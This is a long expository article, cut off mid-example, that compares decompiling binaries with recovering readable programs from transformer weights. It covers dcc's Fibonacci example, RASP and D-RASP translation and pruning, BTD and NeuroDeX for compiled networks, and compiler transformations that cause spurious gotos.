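# Decompiling Software and Decompiling Neural Networks: Which Obstacles Are Shared

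## What it means to decompile a program or a network

Programmers write software as source code, in languages such as C, with named variables, declared types and loops. A processor cannot run source code directly, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine code that lacks most of what made the source readable to humans. A decompiler takes a binary and produces source-like code. Analysts use decompilers on malware, old programs whose source has been lost, and other software they have only as a binary.

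Neural networks pose a similar problem. Training a network produces a large set of numbers, called weights, and the people who trained it can inspect every weight without knowing how the network reaches its answers. Some researchers therefore want to turn the weights into programs that a person can read, and they have borrowed the word "decompilation" for this.

Software decompilation, the older of the two practices, dates back to 1960, when J. K. Donnelly and H. Englander built a decompiler at the US Navy Electronics Laboratory. According to *History of Decompilation (1960-1979)*, Maurice Halstead supervised the project, and programmers in the 1960s used decompilers mainly to move software to new machines. In the 1990s, Cristina Cifuentes developed a decompilation pipeline with stages borrowed from compiler design. In *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, Abusabha and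 Hwang (2026) date the start of the field's modern period to that pipeline.

### One C function, compiled and decompiled

Cifuentes and Gough (1995), in *Decompilation of Binary Programs*, ran their decompiler, dcc, on a small program that prints Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it). The function at its centre, in modern C layout, is this:

```c
/* compute a Fibonacci number recursively */
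unsigned fib(int x)
{
    if (x > 2)
        return fib(x - 1) + fib(x - 2);
    else
        return 1;
}
```

A compiler for the Intel 80286 processor turned the function into fifty bytes. Instructions and data look the same in a binary, so the first stage of decompiling, disassembly, has to separate the two. The decompiler starts at the program's entry point, decodes instructions in sequence, and follows every jump and call. Much of the code it finds is of no interest. Cifuentes and Gough counted 23 procedures in a compiled "hello world" program, only one of which the programmer had written.

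For `fib`, the test and the first recursive call come out as follows, apart from one line of housekeeping:

```
8B 76 06   MOV si, [bp+6]   copy the argument into si
83 FE 02   CMP si, 2        compare si with 2
7E 1E      JLE L1           if it is 2 or less, jump to L1
8B C6      MOV ax, si       copy si into ax
48         DEC ax           take 1 away from ax
50         PUSH ax          pass ax as an argument
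E8 EC FF   CALL proc_1      call this same function
```

Here `si` and `ax` are registers, the handful of storage slots inside the processor. The name `x` has gone, and so has `fib`.

The next stage is lifting, which translates the instructions exactly into a notation that no longer depends on the processor. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) describes this notation as making registers, memory and side effects explicit. Lifted code is hardly easier to read, but later stages need this detail. For example, the `CMP` instruction sets one-bit flags, which `JLE` then tests. These flags have no equivalent in C, and later stages can remove them only if the lifted code shows them.

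The decompiler also builds a control-flow graph, a diagram of the program's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. The graph of `fib` is a diamond. The first block ends in the test and leads to two others, one that makes the two recursive calls and one that sets the result to 1. Both of those lead to a final block that returns.

Data-flow analysis then traces where each value comes from and where it goes. It merges the comparison and the jump into a single condition, `si > 2`. It also follows the copy in `ax` through the subtraction and into the call, and replaces those steps with one expression. Type inference uses similar clues. A two-byte argument that goes through a signed comparison is probably an `int`. *DeCompCert* (2026) gives an example for ARM processors, where an instruction that tests the 32-bit half of a register suggests a 32-bit argument.

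Last comes structuring, which fits the graph to the forms a programmer would use. The diamond becomes an `if` with an `else`, and dcc prints, in slightly tidied layout:

```c
int proc_1(int arg0)
{
    int loc1, loc2;
    loc1 = arg0;          /* a copy of the argument */
    if (loc1 > 2)
        loc2 = proc_1(loc1 - 1) + proc_1(loc1 + -2);
    else
        loc2 = 1;         /* loc2 holds the result */
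    return loc2;
}
```

This computes what the original computed. (The comments are explanatory additions; dcc could not have recovered them.) The names are placeholders, and there are two local variables that the original did not declare. The `+ -2` is there because the compiler subtracted 2 by adding the 16-bit number FFFE, which is equivalent. The result's type has changed from `unsigned` to `int` because nothing inside the function treats it as unsigned. Elsewhere in the program, dcc turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

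Differences like these are unavoidable because many source programs compile to the same binary, and no one can tell from the binary alone which of them the programmer wrote. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the practical goal as code that behaves the same and that a person can read, and *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) defines the task similarly. Modern tools do more at each stage than dcc did, but they follow the same general sequence. The documentation of Ghidra, a widely used open-source decompiler, lists fifteen steps, from choosing an entry point to printing the final C.

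### The parts of a transformer

Attempts to decompile networks mostly concern transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The transformer looks up each token in a table of vectors called the embedding, so a string of five tokens becomes five vectors, each with perhaps a few hundred entries. Many models also add a vector for the token's position, taken from a second table.

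These vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far.

The layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several heads that work side by side, and what a head adds at position *i* is

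$$W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j* and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The shares in each row add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable things. Two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, settle where it reads from, by producing the shares; $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies and in what form.

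The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

All the matrices here consist of weights. Training fixes them, and they are the same for every input. The vectors $x_j$ and the shares $A_{ij}$ are activations, which the network computes each time it runs.

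### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

Matrix products are an awkward way to write down an algorithm. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed a small programming language called RASP, in which every operation matches something a transformer can do. Two lines of it reverse a string:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==);
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens);
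```

Given `"hey"`, the program returns `"yeh"`. The built-in `tokens` is the input itself, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. The `select` operation compares positions in pairs and fills in a grid of true and false:

| | h | e | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | F | F | **T** |
| position 1 | F | **T** | F |
| position 2 | **T** | F | F |

For position 0, `length - indices - 1` is 2, so the first row selects the letter at position 2. The `aggregate` operation then averages the selected values in each row, or copies the value if the row selects only one. A different program uses `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, where each position selects all the positions that hold the same letter. A third operation, `selector_width`, counts them, so `"hello"` gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

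In RASP, a `select` followed by an `aggregate` corresponds to an attention head, and arithmetic and comparisons within a single position correspond to MLP layers. *Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, adds that the sequences of values a program holds as it runs correspond roughly to the residual stream. RASP also shares the limits of a transformer. It has no loop whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

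In the original RASP, any position can attend to any other, as the reversal program requires. In most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses the same restriction in D-RASP, a dialect designed as a target for decompiling trained transformers.

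### Weights as a kind of binary

The comparison between the two fields is older than these tools. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah laid it out part by part in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022). The table below follows his list and adds the counterparts from the Fibonacci example.

| Software | The `fib` example | Neural network |
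|---|---|---|
| Binary | Fifty bytes of machine code | Weights, also called parameters |
| Processor, or other machine that runs the binary | Intel 80286 | Architecture |
| Contents of memory during a run | Registers and stack | Activations |
| Variable, at some place in memory | `x`, held in `si` | Feature, held by one neuron or along a direction in the activations |

A neuron here is a single entry in a layer's activations, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a car in a photograph.

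The table rests on an argument about size. A network is a function whose input space grows exponentially with the length of the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible strings of fifty tokens, so nobody can understand such a function by going through what it does case by case. To get around this, Olah considers studying toy networks with few inputs, or looking only at the neighbourhood of one example. One can also hope that realistic inputs fill a much smaller space, but that space is still vast, because in almost any photograph, almost any object could be entering from any side.

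Reverse engineers of software face input spaces just as large, and they cope by reading the code. Even for `fib`, which takes a 16-bit number, a complete table of answers would need 65,536 entries of two bytes each, or 128 kilobytes, but fifty bytes of machine code can compute them all. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every possible input, so in principle someone could understand the network by understanding its weights.

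The argument is limited because a table of answers is also a finite description, and so is a program too tangled for anyone to follow. `fib` is intelligible because its description is short and its parts mean something. Olah concludes that taking apart a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program. It also depends on finding the network's variables, since a line like `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for.

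### What counts as network decompilation

Decompiling a neural network means recovering a readable, executable program from its trained weights. The weights θ and the architecture together fix a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs. The recovered program *P* must be written in a definite language, run without calling the network, and accept every input in the domain, of any length. Its output *P(x)* should equal $f_\theta(x)$ on all or nearly all inputs, and a person must be able to follow how it works. *P* must also be derived from the weights, so that its steps correspond to steps the network takes.

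Agreement is the easiest of these requirements to measure. Huang and colleagues report match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position scored in training. They accept a program as faithful at 90 percent or above, which would be a low bar for a decompiled C function. Readability has no comparable measure, so they use the number of lines as a stand-in. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, have much the same aim, which they call algorithm extraction, and emphasise that no human-written program serves as the target. It is disputed whether a trained network contains a program to recover, since nobody wrote one.

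Most research on the insides of transformers looks for circuits rather than programs. A circuit is the set of heads, MLP layers and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour, usually on inputs that follow one template. Suppose a network copies strings in which no character repeats. To choose the next character, it has to find the character it has just copied in the original string and take the one after it. Huang and colleagues point out that a circuit for this task would connect the output to every position where the match might occur, and that a longer string would need a different circuit. In a program, a single `aggregate` covers all of those connections for strings of any length.

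Training a simple imitation of a network also differs from decompiling it, because the imitation is built only from the network's inputs and outputs. A decision tree or short script fitted to those outputs may be perfectly readable, but it need not reflect how the network produces them. Similarly, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop would pass every test against the binary of `fib`, but its reader would never learn that the binary is recursive. For networks, the difference matters most on inputs that nobody has tried. The only evidence that an imitation is right about those inputs is the sample it was fitted to, while a program derived from the weights is also supported by the network's mechanism.

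An experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) enforced this separation strictly. Two AI agents received the weights and architecture of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout, along with the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights in Python but could not run any layer of the network or simulate the game, so they could not imitate the network's behaviour. Both had to write the network's strategy as Python code, and both found that it ignores the bricks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also decompiled the network and matched it in every game state. The network was a favourable test case, though, because another AI model had written its weights directly and set only about 4 percent of them, whereas ordinary training on the same game set nearly all of a network's weights.

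*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), an earlier paper in the same line of work, calls this kind of task "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". Network decompilation can also involve running the network. Huang and colleagues start with the weights, then run the network many times to find out which parts of the translation they can delete.

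A prose description may be correct and useful without being a decompilation. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports a test in which a model received the middle layers of a small character-level transformer and had to say, without running them, what kind of text the network had learned from. A correct answer would be useful to an auditor, but nobody could execute it or compare it with the network input by input.

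### What a recovered program would be good for

Cifuentes and Gough listed uses for decompiling software, such as recovering lost source code, checking a binary for viruses before its first run, and confirming that a compiler had translated a program correctly. The hopes for networks are similar. Elhage and colleagues note that developers and users keep discovering new abilities in large models, some of them harmful, years after training. If a model could be decompiled into a readable program, someone could look for such abilities in advance. Engineers could also check the program with the methods they already apply to software, by testing its parts separately or proving that some output can never occur.

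A good enough program could run in place of the network. *BlockCert* (2025) describes a modest step towards this, in which the blocks of a transformer are stored in a format simple enough for a small, auditable interpreter to execute. In its experiments, the format holds the original weights unchanged, so the model is no easier to understand than before.

Huang and colleagues obtained their readable programs from small transformers, each trained on one task, such as sorting integers or matching brackets. They think an entire language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but they consider it plausible that such a model contains short programs for particular subtasks.

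## Exact translation and readable translation

A decompiler can succeed by translating low-level code exactly, so that the new version behaves like the old one in every case, or by producing something a person can read. Neither guarantees the other. A lifted binary is exact but nearly unreadable, and a tidy C function may contain a mistake that its reader never notices.

Designers of software decompilers often have to favour either exactness or readability. Abusabha and Hwang contrast C-Decompiler, whose analyses mainly remove low-level clutter, with FoxDec, which puts exactness first. FoxDec checks its control-flow graphs with Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. When it cannot work out a variable's type, it outputs C code that reinterprets the raw bytes. This code can be recompiled but is hard to read.

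With networks, exact translation is nearly free, and almost all of the difficulty lies in making the result readable.

### Instructions, data and computed jumps

Even finding the instructions in a binary can go wrong. The first instruction of `fib` is the three bytes `8B 76 06`, which copy the argument into a register. A disassembler that starts one byte late reads `76 06`, which is also a valid instruction, a conditional jump to a point six bytes further on. The next bytes, `83 FE 02`, then decode correctly, so the mistake is easy to miss. Such errors are possible because instructions on x86 processors (the family that includes the 80286) vary in length, and nearly any byte can begin one. Compilers may also place constants and tables among the instructions, and a disassembler that reaches a table will decode it as plausible but meaningless instructions.

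Following the jumps from the entry point, as dcc does, avoids much of this if each jump has its destination written into it, but some jumps do not. For a C `switch` statement with many cases, a compiler often stores a table of addresses and emits an instruction that fetches one of them and jumps there. To work out which addresses the instruction can fetch, a decompiler needs data-flow analysis, which requires the control-flow graph that the decompiler is still building.

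No algorithm can solve this problem for every program. Abusabha and Hwang describe a system by Cifuentes and colleagues that worked around it by running the binary and observing where its jumps went. But a run reveals only the paths taken for one input. Researchers have also built lifters with formal guarantees, but the titles that Shimane and colleagues list show that these guarantees are narrow. One covers x86-64 binaries compiled from C, and another covers only "a subset" of x86-64 binaries.

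Networks have none of these problems. A file of weights normally comes with the architecture, so every number belongs to a known matrix. In a standard transformer, no jump depends on the data, so every input of a given length goes through the same operations in the same order. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, are a partial exception, but the file also contains the rule for choosing those weights. Someone decompiling a network therefore starts with a complete and exact description of the computation, which an analyst of binaries may never obtain.

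### Networks compiled into executables

Deep-learning compilers such as TVM and Glow can turn a trained network into a standalone executable that runs efficiently on a phone or another small device. Anyone who has only the executable must first recover the network from the machine code, and several tools do this.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) presented a decompiler called BTD in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*. A deep-learning compiler usually turns each operator, such as a convolution, into one machine-code function, though it sometimes fuses neighbouring operators into one. BTD first uses a small neural network to predict which operator each function implements. It then runs the executable once and records the memory addresses that each function reads and writes. If one function reads from an address that another wrote to, BTD connects their operators.

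Recovering the sizes of the operators takes more work. BTD traces how a function computes one of its outputs and writes the computation as a formula over memory addresses. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image, so its formula is a sum of products of inputs and weights. Suppose the four inputs in a formula lie 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the first. Each number takes four bytes, so the inputs form two pairs of neighboring numbers, and the kernel must be 2 by 2. The second pair starts 12 bytes after the first, so each row of the image holds three numbers. Once BTD has these sizes, it can copy the weights out of memory and arrange them correctly.

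Liu and colleagues tried BTD on 65 executables, nearly all of them image-recognition networks, from eight versions of three compilers. They rebuilt the networks from BTD's output, recompiled them and compared the new executables with the originals on 100 photographs. Labels and confidence scores had to agree up to rounding error. BTD recovered 59 of the 65 executables correctly. The other six were all compiled from ResNet18, and experienced users could quickly repair three of them. In the worst case, TVM had stored the weights of one convolution in an unexpected order, and BTD got about 73,000 of the network's 11.7 million parameters wrong.

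These figures probably overstate BTD's performance. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that 57.9 percent of BTD's training data for TVM also appeared in its test data, as did 18.3 percent for Glow. When they removed the overlap and retrained BTD's operator classifier, its average accuracy fell to between 55 and 80 percent, depending on the compiler version and settings. BTD's later steps still worked. Once Li and colleagues corrected the operator labels, BTD recovered every network they tested.

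Their own tool, NeuroDeX, uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to identify operators in code that Ghidra has decompiled. It labelled about 99 percent of operators correctly in TVM executables and 98 percent in Glow executables. Across 88 executables with ordinary weights, the rebuilt networks were nearly identical to the originals after some error correction. On eight executables with quantized weights, which the compiler had rounded to integers to save space, the rebuilt network's top answer matched the executable's only 72 percent of the time. One method of quantizing gives each layer its own scaling factor, and in the machine code these factors are hard to tell from other multiplications. NeuroDeX estimates them by training the rebuilt network to reproduce the executable's answers, so this part of the result imitates the executable's behavior rather than translating its code.

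Even so, these executables are unusually easy to decompile, because they share the regular structure of the networks they implement. Liu and colleagues found no overlapping instructions or embedded data in them, even after heavy optimization. A single valid input, which can be a meaningless image, is enough to run all of the network's code.

For VGG16, one of the networks in both studies, a perfect result consists of 41 operators and 138 million weights. The network's developers had all of this before they compiled it, but they did not learn from it how the network recognizes a dog. Network decompilation starts with these operators and weights.

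### Rewriting a transformer in D-RASP

Huang and colleagues' method follows the same two steps, first translating a transformer exactly into D-RASP and then reducing the translation to something readable.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables. At each position *i*, `token` is a list with one entry for every symbol in the vocabulary, 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for the rest. The other variable, `pos`, does the same for the position's number. Every entry therefore has a known meaning, which is rarely true of the entries in a residual stream. The two variables contain everything the network starts with, because its first residual stream is

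$$x_i = E\,\mathrm{token}(i) + P\,\mathrm{pos}(i)$$

where *E* is the table of token embeddings and *P* the table of position vectors.

An attention head gives every pair of positions a score, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, for how strongly position *i* should attend to position *j*. Each $x$ is a sum of two parts, so in the first layer the score is a sum of four:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{token}(i)^\top \left(E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E\right) \mathrm{token}(j) \\
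+\;&\mathrm{token}(i)^\top \left(E^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\right) \mathrm{pos}(j) \\
+\;&\mathrm{pos}(i)^\top \left(P^\top W_Q^\top W_K E\right) \mathrm{token}(j) \\
+\;&\mathrm{pos}(i)^\top \left(P^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\right) \mathrm{pos}(j)
\end{aligned}
$$

Each line becomes one `select` operation. The matrix in brackets is calculated directly from the weights and becomes part of the program. In the top line, the matrix has a row and a column for every symbol. Its entry for row "q" and column "u" is how much a "q" at position *i* and a "u" at position *j* add to the score. The bottom line depends only on the two positions, so it can express a rule such as "attend to the previous position".

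Selectors in D-RASP hold these scores instead of the true or false values used in the original RASP. An `aggregate` operation adds the four selectors and converts the totals into shares of attention with the softmax function, as the transformer does. It then averages a variable, using those shares as weights. Each first-layer head needs two `aggregate` lines, one to average `token` and one to average `pos`.

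An MLP layer becomes an `element_wise_op` operation, which can apply any function to the variables at one position. At this stage the function is the original MLP, so the translation reproduces the layer without explaining it. Finally, `project` operations turn each variable into scores for the next token, and the program adds up these scores.

Theorem 3.2 in the paper proves that this works for a GPT-2-style transformer of any depth. The resulting program has exactly the same outputs as the network, and simple linear formulas recover the residual stream at every layer from the program's variables. The earlier outline of a transformer left out layer normalization. Before each attention or MLP layer, the network subtracts the mean from the residual stream's entries and divides them by their standard deviation. This divisor depends on all the entries, so the network's sums no longer split into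 separate terms. The theorem's one condition is that a constant can replace the divisor.

Real transformers do not meet this condition exactly. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models met it after some further training, with little loss of performance. In their own experiments, they learn the constants and then check whether the altered network still gives the same answers. So although the theorem is exact, applying it to a trained network gives an approximation that needs testing each time.

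### How the program grows with depth

Huang and colleagues trained two transformers to find the most frequent letter in a string. Both had four heads per layer and 256 entries in the residual stream. The model with one layer translated into 56 lines of D-RASP, and the model with four layers translated into 16,201,616 lines.

In the smaller network, each of the four heads needs four `select` lines and two `aggregate` lines, for a total of 24 lines. The heads' eight outputs, together with `token` and `pos`, make ten variables. Assuming the MLP splits into a separate operation for each of these variables, it adds ten lines and ten more variables. Each of the 20 variables then needs a `project` line, and two closing lines bring the total to 56.

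In a deeper network, all 20 variables go on to the next layer, where each head needs a selector for every pair of them:

| Layer | Variables coming in | `select` and `aggregate` lines | MLP lines | Variables going out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,680 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,008,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Adding the 20,000 `project` lines and two closing lines brings the total to 16,201,616 lines. Each variable stands for one path that information can take through the network, and each extra layer multiplies the number of paths by ten. The width of the residual stream does not affect the count. Older translations of transformers into formal logic usually need a formula for each entry in the residual stream, and few of those entries mean anything by themselves.

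Lifting a binary also makes it longer, but roughly in proportion, since each instruction becomes a few simpler steps. The exact translation of a transformer into D-RASP grows exponentially with the network's depth. The network stays compact because it adds vectors together, and D-RASP gets its meaningful variables by undoing those additions. So although exact translation is easy for a transformer in principle, the result would be too long to read and, for a large model, too long to store.

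### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues simplify the network without writing out the sixteen million lines. They put an adjustable gate on every connection between the network's embeddings, heads and MLPs. An optimizer then tries to close as many gates as possible while keeping the network's output probabilities close to the original ones. Closing a gate replaces the information on that connection with a constant. If the output barely changes, the later component was making no important use of that information, and the connection can be removed. At the same time, the optimizer learns the constants that replace the divisors in layer normalization.

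After this first round of pruning, Huang and colleagues unfold the remaining connections into separate paths, split the MLPs where possible, and prune again. In a third round, they unfold and prune the selectors. They run the whole procedure many times with different penalties on size and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

The remaining program still contains matrices of learned numbers. Huang and colleagues try to replace these with primitives, simple operations from a library they wrote by hand. One matrix in the library, `k==q`, selects positions where two variables hold the same value. Another, `k==q-1`, selects the preceding position. For MLPs, a primitive called "harden" sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. They keep a primitive only if the match accuracy stays high enough. Otherwise, they train the matrix further to push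 its numbers towards zero and whole values, which makes any pattern easier to see.

In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of `select` operations, 30 percent of `project` operations and 19 percent of MLP operations. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps or sample inputs and outputs, so "readable" here often means a few lines of code with some fairly clear pictures. The replacements also lowered the match accuracy of two published programs to 80 and 86 percent, although other networks trained on the same two tasks gave programs above 90 percent.

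For the most frequent letter, both networks ended up as the same three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "banana", with the marker BOS at the beginning and the marker SEP at the end, where the answer is read. The empty brackets in the first line mean there is no selector, so every position gets an equal share of attention. At SEP, `a1` therefore holds the frequency of each token: 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 each for "b" and the two markers. The second line turns the letters' frequencies into scores and ignores the markers. The letter "a" scores highest, which is the right answer.

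The program agreed with the one-layer network on 99 percent of inputs and with the four-layer network on practically all of them. Huang and colleagues also trained the one-layer network ten times from different random starting points. Pruning the ten networks left seven different sets of connections, because different heads had learned to perform the computation, but all ten networks yielded this same program. A circuit diagram would therefore have shown seven mechanisms for the same algorithm.

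### Copying, sorting and matching brackets

A longer program comes from a two-layer network that copies a list of numbers in which none repeats. Without its final bias and its special handling of markers, it is:

```
s1      = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1      = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2      = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2      = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
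```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, and the network has already copied the first two numbers. The first two lines label every position with the token before it:

| `token` | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | – | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 |

The current token is the 23 on the right. The third line finds the position where `a1` is 23, which holds 6. The fourth line fetches the 6, and the fifth makes it the next output. After the final 9, the only match is at SEP, which is not a number, so the bias produces the end marker EOS. A special rule at SEP starts the copying with 14.

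Interpretability researchers call this two-step lookup an induction head and had already found it in real language models. Theorists had also predicted that transformers would copy this way. The pipeline recovered it automatically, with a primitive for every operation, and the resulting program matched the network on 94 percent of inputs.

In a June 2026 blog post, Aleksandra Bakalova, who co-wrote the paper, explains that the program for sorting integers relies mainly on a single `select`, which gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. The resulting average puts some weight on several candidates, and an MLP sharpens it into a single choice. No primitive fitted that MLP well enough, so Huang and colleagues worked out its role from sample inputs.

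Another network had to identify which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, with "a" for opening, "b" for closing, and at most four levels of nesting. This requires counting, but attention produces averages, in which each symbol counts for less as the string gets longer. The network solves this by using the share of the BOS marker, which occurs exactly once, as a unit. An opening bracket is allowed if the share of "a" exceeds the share of "b" by less than four times the share of BOS. A closing bracket is allowed if the share of "a" is larger than that of "b", and the string may end if the two are equal.

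A decompiled program describes a network at one moment in its training. Huang and colleagues decompiled a network after 3,300 training steps and again when training had finished. The network worked on lists in which single numbers can repeat but no adjacent pair does. The earlier program matches the last two tokens with two separate selectors and adds the scores. The later program first uses an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. The network's accuracy hardly changed between the two, so testing its answers would have given little hint that its method had changed.

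### Which networks could be decompiled

The training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested the networks on inputs of up to 150. They expected decompilation to work only for networks that still gave correct answers on the longer inputs, an ability known as length generalization. Earlier research had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program for the task.

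On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and counting, at least one network generalized in this way, and Huang and colleagues decompiled networks for all eight. They could not decompile any for the other three tasks: copying with repeats, addition, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. They take these failures as a sign that the networks had learned no compact algorithm.

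The other tests used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks for 14 of the languages generalized, and nine of these could be decompiled. Networks for the other three did not generalize and could not be decompiled.

In the five networks that generalized but could not be decompiled, no constant could replace the divisor in layer normalization. Huang and colleagues describe such failures as uncommon, but five in 14 is more than a third. One of the five had learned nested brackets with at most three levels. The method worked for limits of two, four and twelve levels, so the task itself is very unlikely to be the obstacle. This network probably came to rely on the divisor, and a method that could handle layer normalization would probably find a program similar to those for the other limits.

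The result of eight out of eight also depends on which networks Huang and colleagues chose. For each task, they trained networks with many different settings and kept the one that generalized best. When they took one architecture per task and trained it from ten random starting points, they could decompile 56 of the 80 networks. They could decompile all ten networks for sorting and for finding the most frequent letter, but only one of the ten for counting from one number to another. The link with generalization was also looser than in the main results. On one task, none of the ten networks generalized, yet they could decompile two, while on another all ten generalized and they could decompile only seven.

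All of these networks are tiny by current standards, with at most four layers and 256 entries in the residual stream, and each learned a single artificial task. They add a vector for each position to the token embeddings, as GPT-2 does. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalization is best developed for it, but most modern language models handle position differently. Many rotate the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that depends on the position. These models have no position table *P*, so the split into four selectors would need a new derivation.

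In larger models, some variables could also lack a clear meaning. If an MLP's output passes through an attention layer into another MLP, the translation may have to use a variable whose entries are as unlabelled as the residual stream's. The theory permits this, but Huang and colleagues encountered no such case in their small networks.

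## Undoing what the compiler or the training process did

A lifted binary still reflects every change the compiler made, and a decompiler has to reverse those changes to recover something like the source. Programmers often call some of them irreversible. Strictly speaking, nearly all of them are, because many source programs compile to the same binary. It is more useful to compare the changes by how much of the source each one makes unrecoverable.

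### Three kinds of loss

A decompiler can invert some changes completely once its designers know about them. It can invert others only up to an equivalent program. When dcc turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, the behavior survived, but nothing in the binary could settle which form the programmer had used. Still other changes erase part of the source for good. Comments never reach the binary, and neither does dead code, which can never run or has no effect. If a line of source reads `if (DEBUG) print_state();` and `DEBUG` is 0, the compiler drops the line, and no analysis of the binary can bring it back. (Stripping a binary erases names just as thoroughly, although a decompiler can sometimes guess them.)

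Division by a constant is a change that a decompiler can invert completely. Processors divide slowly, so for `n / 10`, where `n` is an unsigned 32-bit number, a compiler typically emits a multiplication by 0xCCCCCCCD and a right shift of 35 bits. In decimal the constant is 3,435,973,837, and the shift divides by 2^35 and drops the remainder:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3435973837 \cdot n}{2^{35}} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} \right\rfloor$$

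This works because a tenth of 2^35 is 3,435,973,836.8, which the compiler rounds up. Rounding up makes the quotient slightly too large, but by less than 0.025 for any 32-bit number. The fractional part of *n*/10 is at most 0.9, so the error cannot push the result up to the next whole number. For 87, the quotient is about 8.7000000005, and the shift leaves 8.

Reverse engineers call a fixed sequence like this an idiom. A decompiler with a rule for it divides 2^35 by the constant, gets almost exactly 10, and prints `n / 10`. Without the rule, it prints a multiplication and a shift, which is correct but hard to understand. Programmers rarely write the multiplication by hand.

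### Where spurious gotos come from

Changes to a program's control flow are harder to reverse. A decompiler's structuring stage matches pieces of the control-flow graph against standard shapes, such as the diamond that became an `if` with an `else` in `fib`. When no shape fits, many decompilers remove one edge from the graph, write it as a `goto` (a statement that jumps to a labelled line), and try again. A function with many gotos is hard to follow.

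Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, traced these gotos to their causes. They compiled Coreutils, a package of standard command-line tools, with the GCC compiler. They ran the commercial decompiler Hex-Rays on 1,150 of the compiled functions, and its output contained 3,002 gotos. GCC can save its working version of a program after each optimization pass, so they could search the saved files for the pass that introduced a goto, then switch that pass off and see whether the goto disappeared. They found nine kinds of transformation that caused the gotos. Those that run even when the user turns optimization off account for about 17 percent of the spurious gotos, meaning gotos with no counterpart in the source.

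Their main example adapts code from the Linux kernel's job scheduler. With shorter variable names and added comments, it is:

```c
int schedule_job(int next, int fast, int mode)
{
    if (next && fast) {
        complete_job();
        if (mode == EARLY_EXIT)    /* leave early */
            goto cleanup;
        next_job();
    }
    refresh_jobs();
    if (fast)                      /* second test of "fast" */
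        fast_unlock();
cleanup:                           /* every path ends here */
    complete_job();
    log_workers();
    return job_status(fast);
}
```

The one goto here is deliberate, since C programmers often jump to shared clean-up code. If the first condition holds and `mode` is not `EARLY_EXIT`, then `fast` must be true, so testing it again after `refresh_jobs()` is unnecessary. GCC avoids the second test with an optimization called jump threading. It puts a copy of `refresh_jobs()` inside the first block and jumps from there straight to `fast_unlock()`.

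The new jump lands in the middle of what used to be an `if` statement, and no stock shape fits that. An algorithm from an earlier decompiler, Phoenix, produces this body (with the labels shortened):

```c
    if (a0 && a1) {
        complete_job();
        if (EARLY_EXIT == a2)
            goto L2;
        next_job();
        refresh_jobs();
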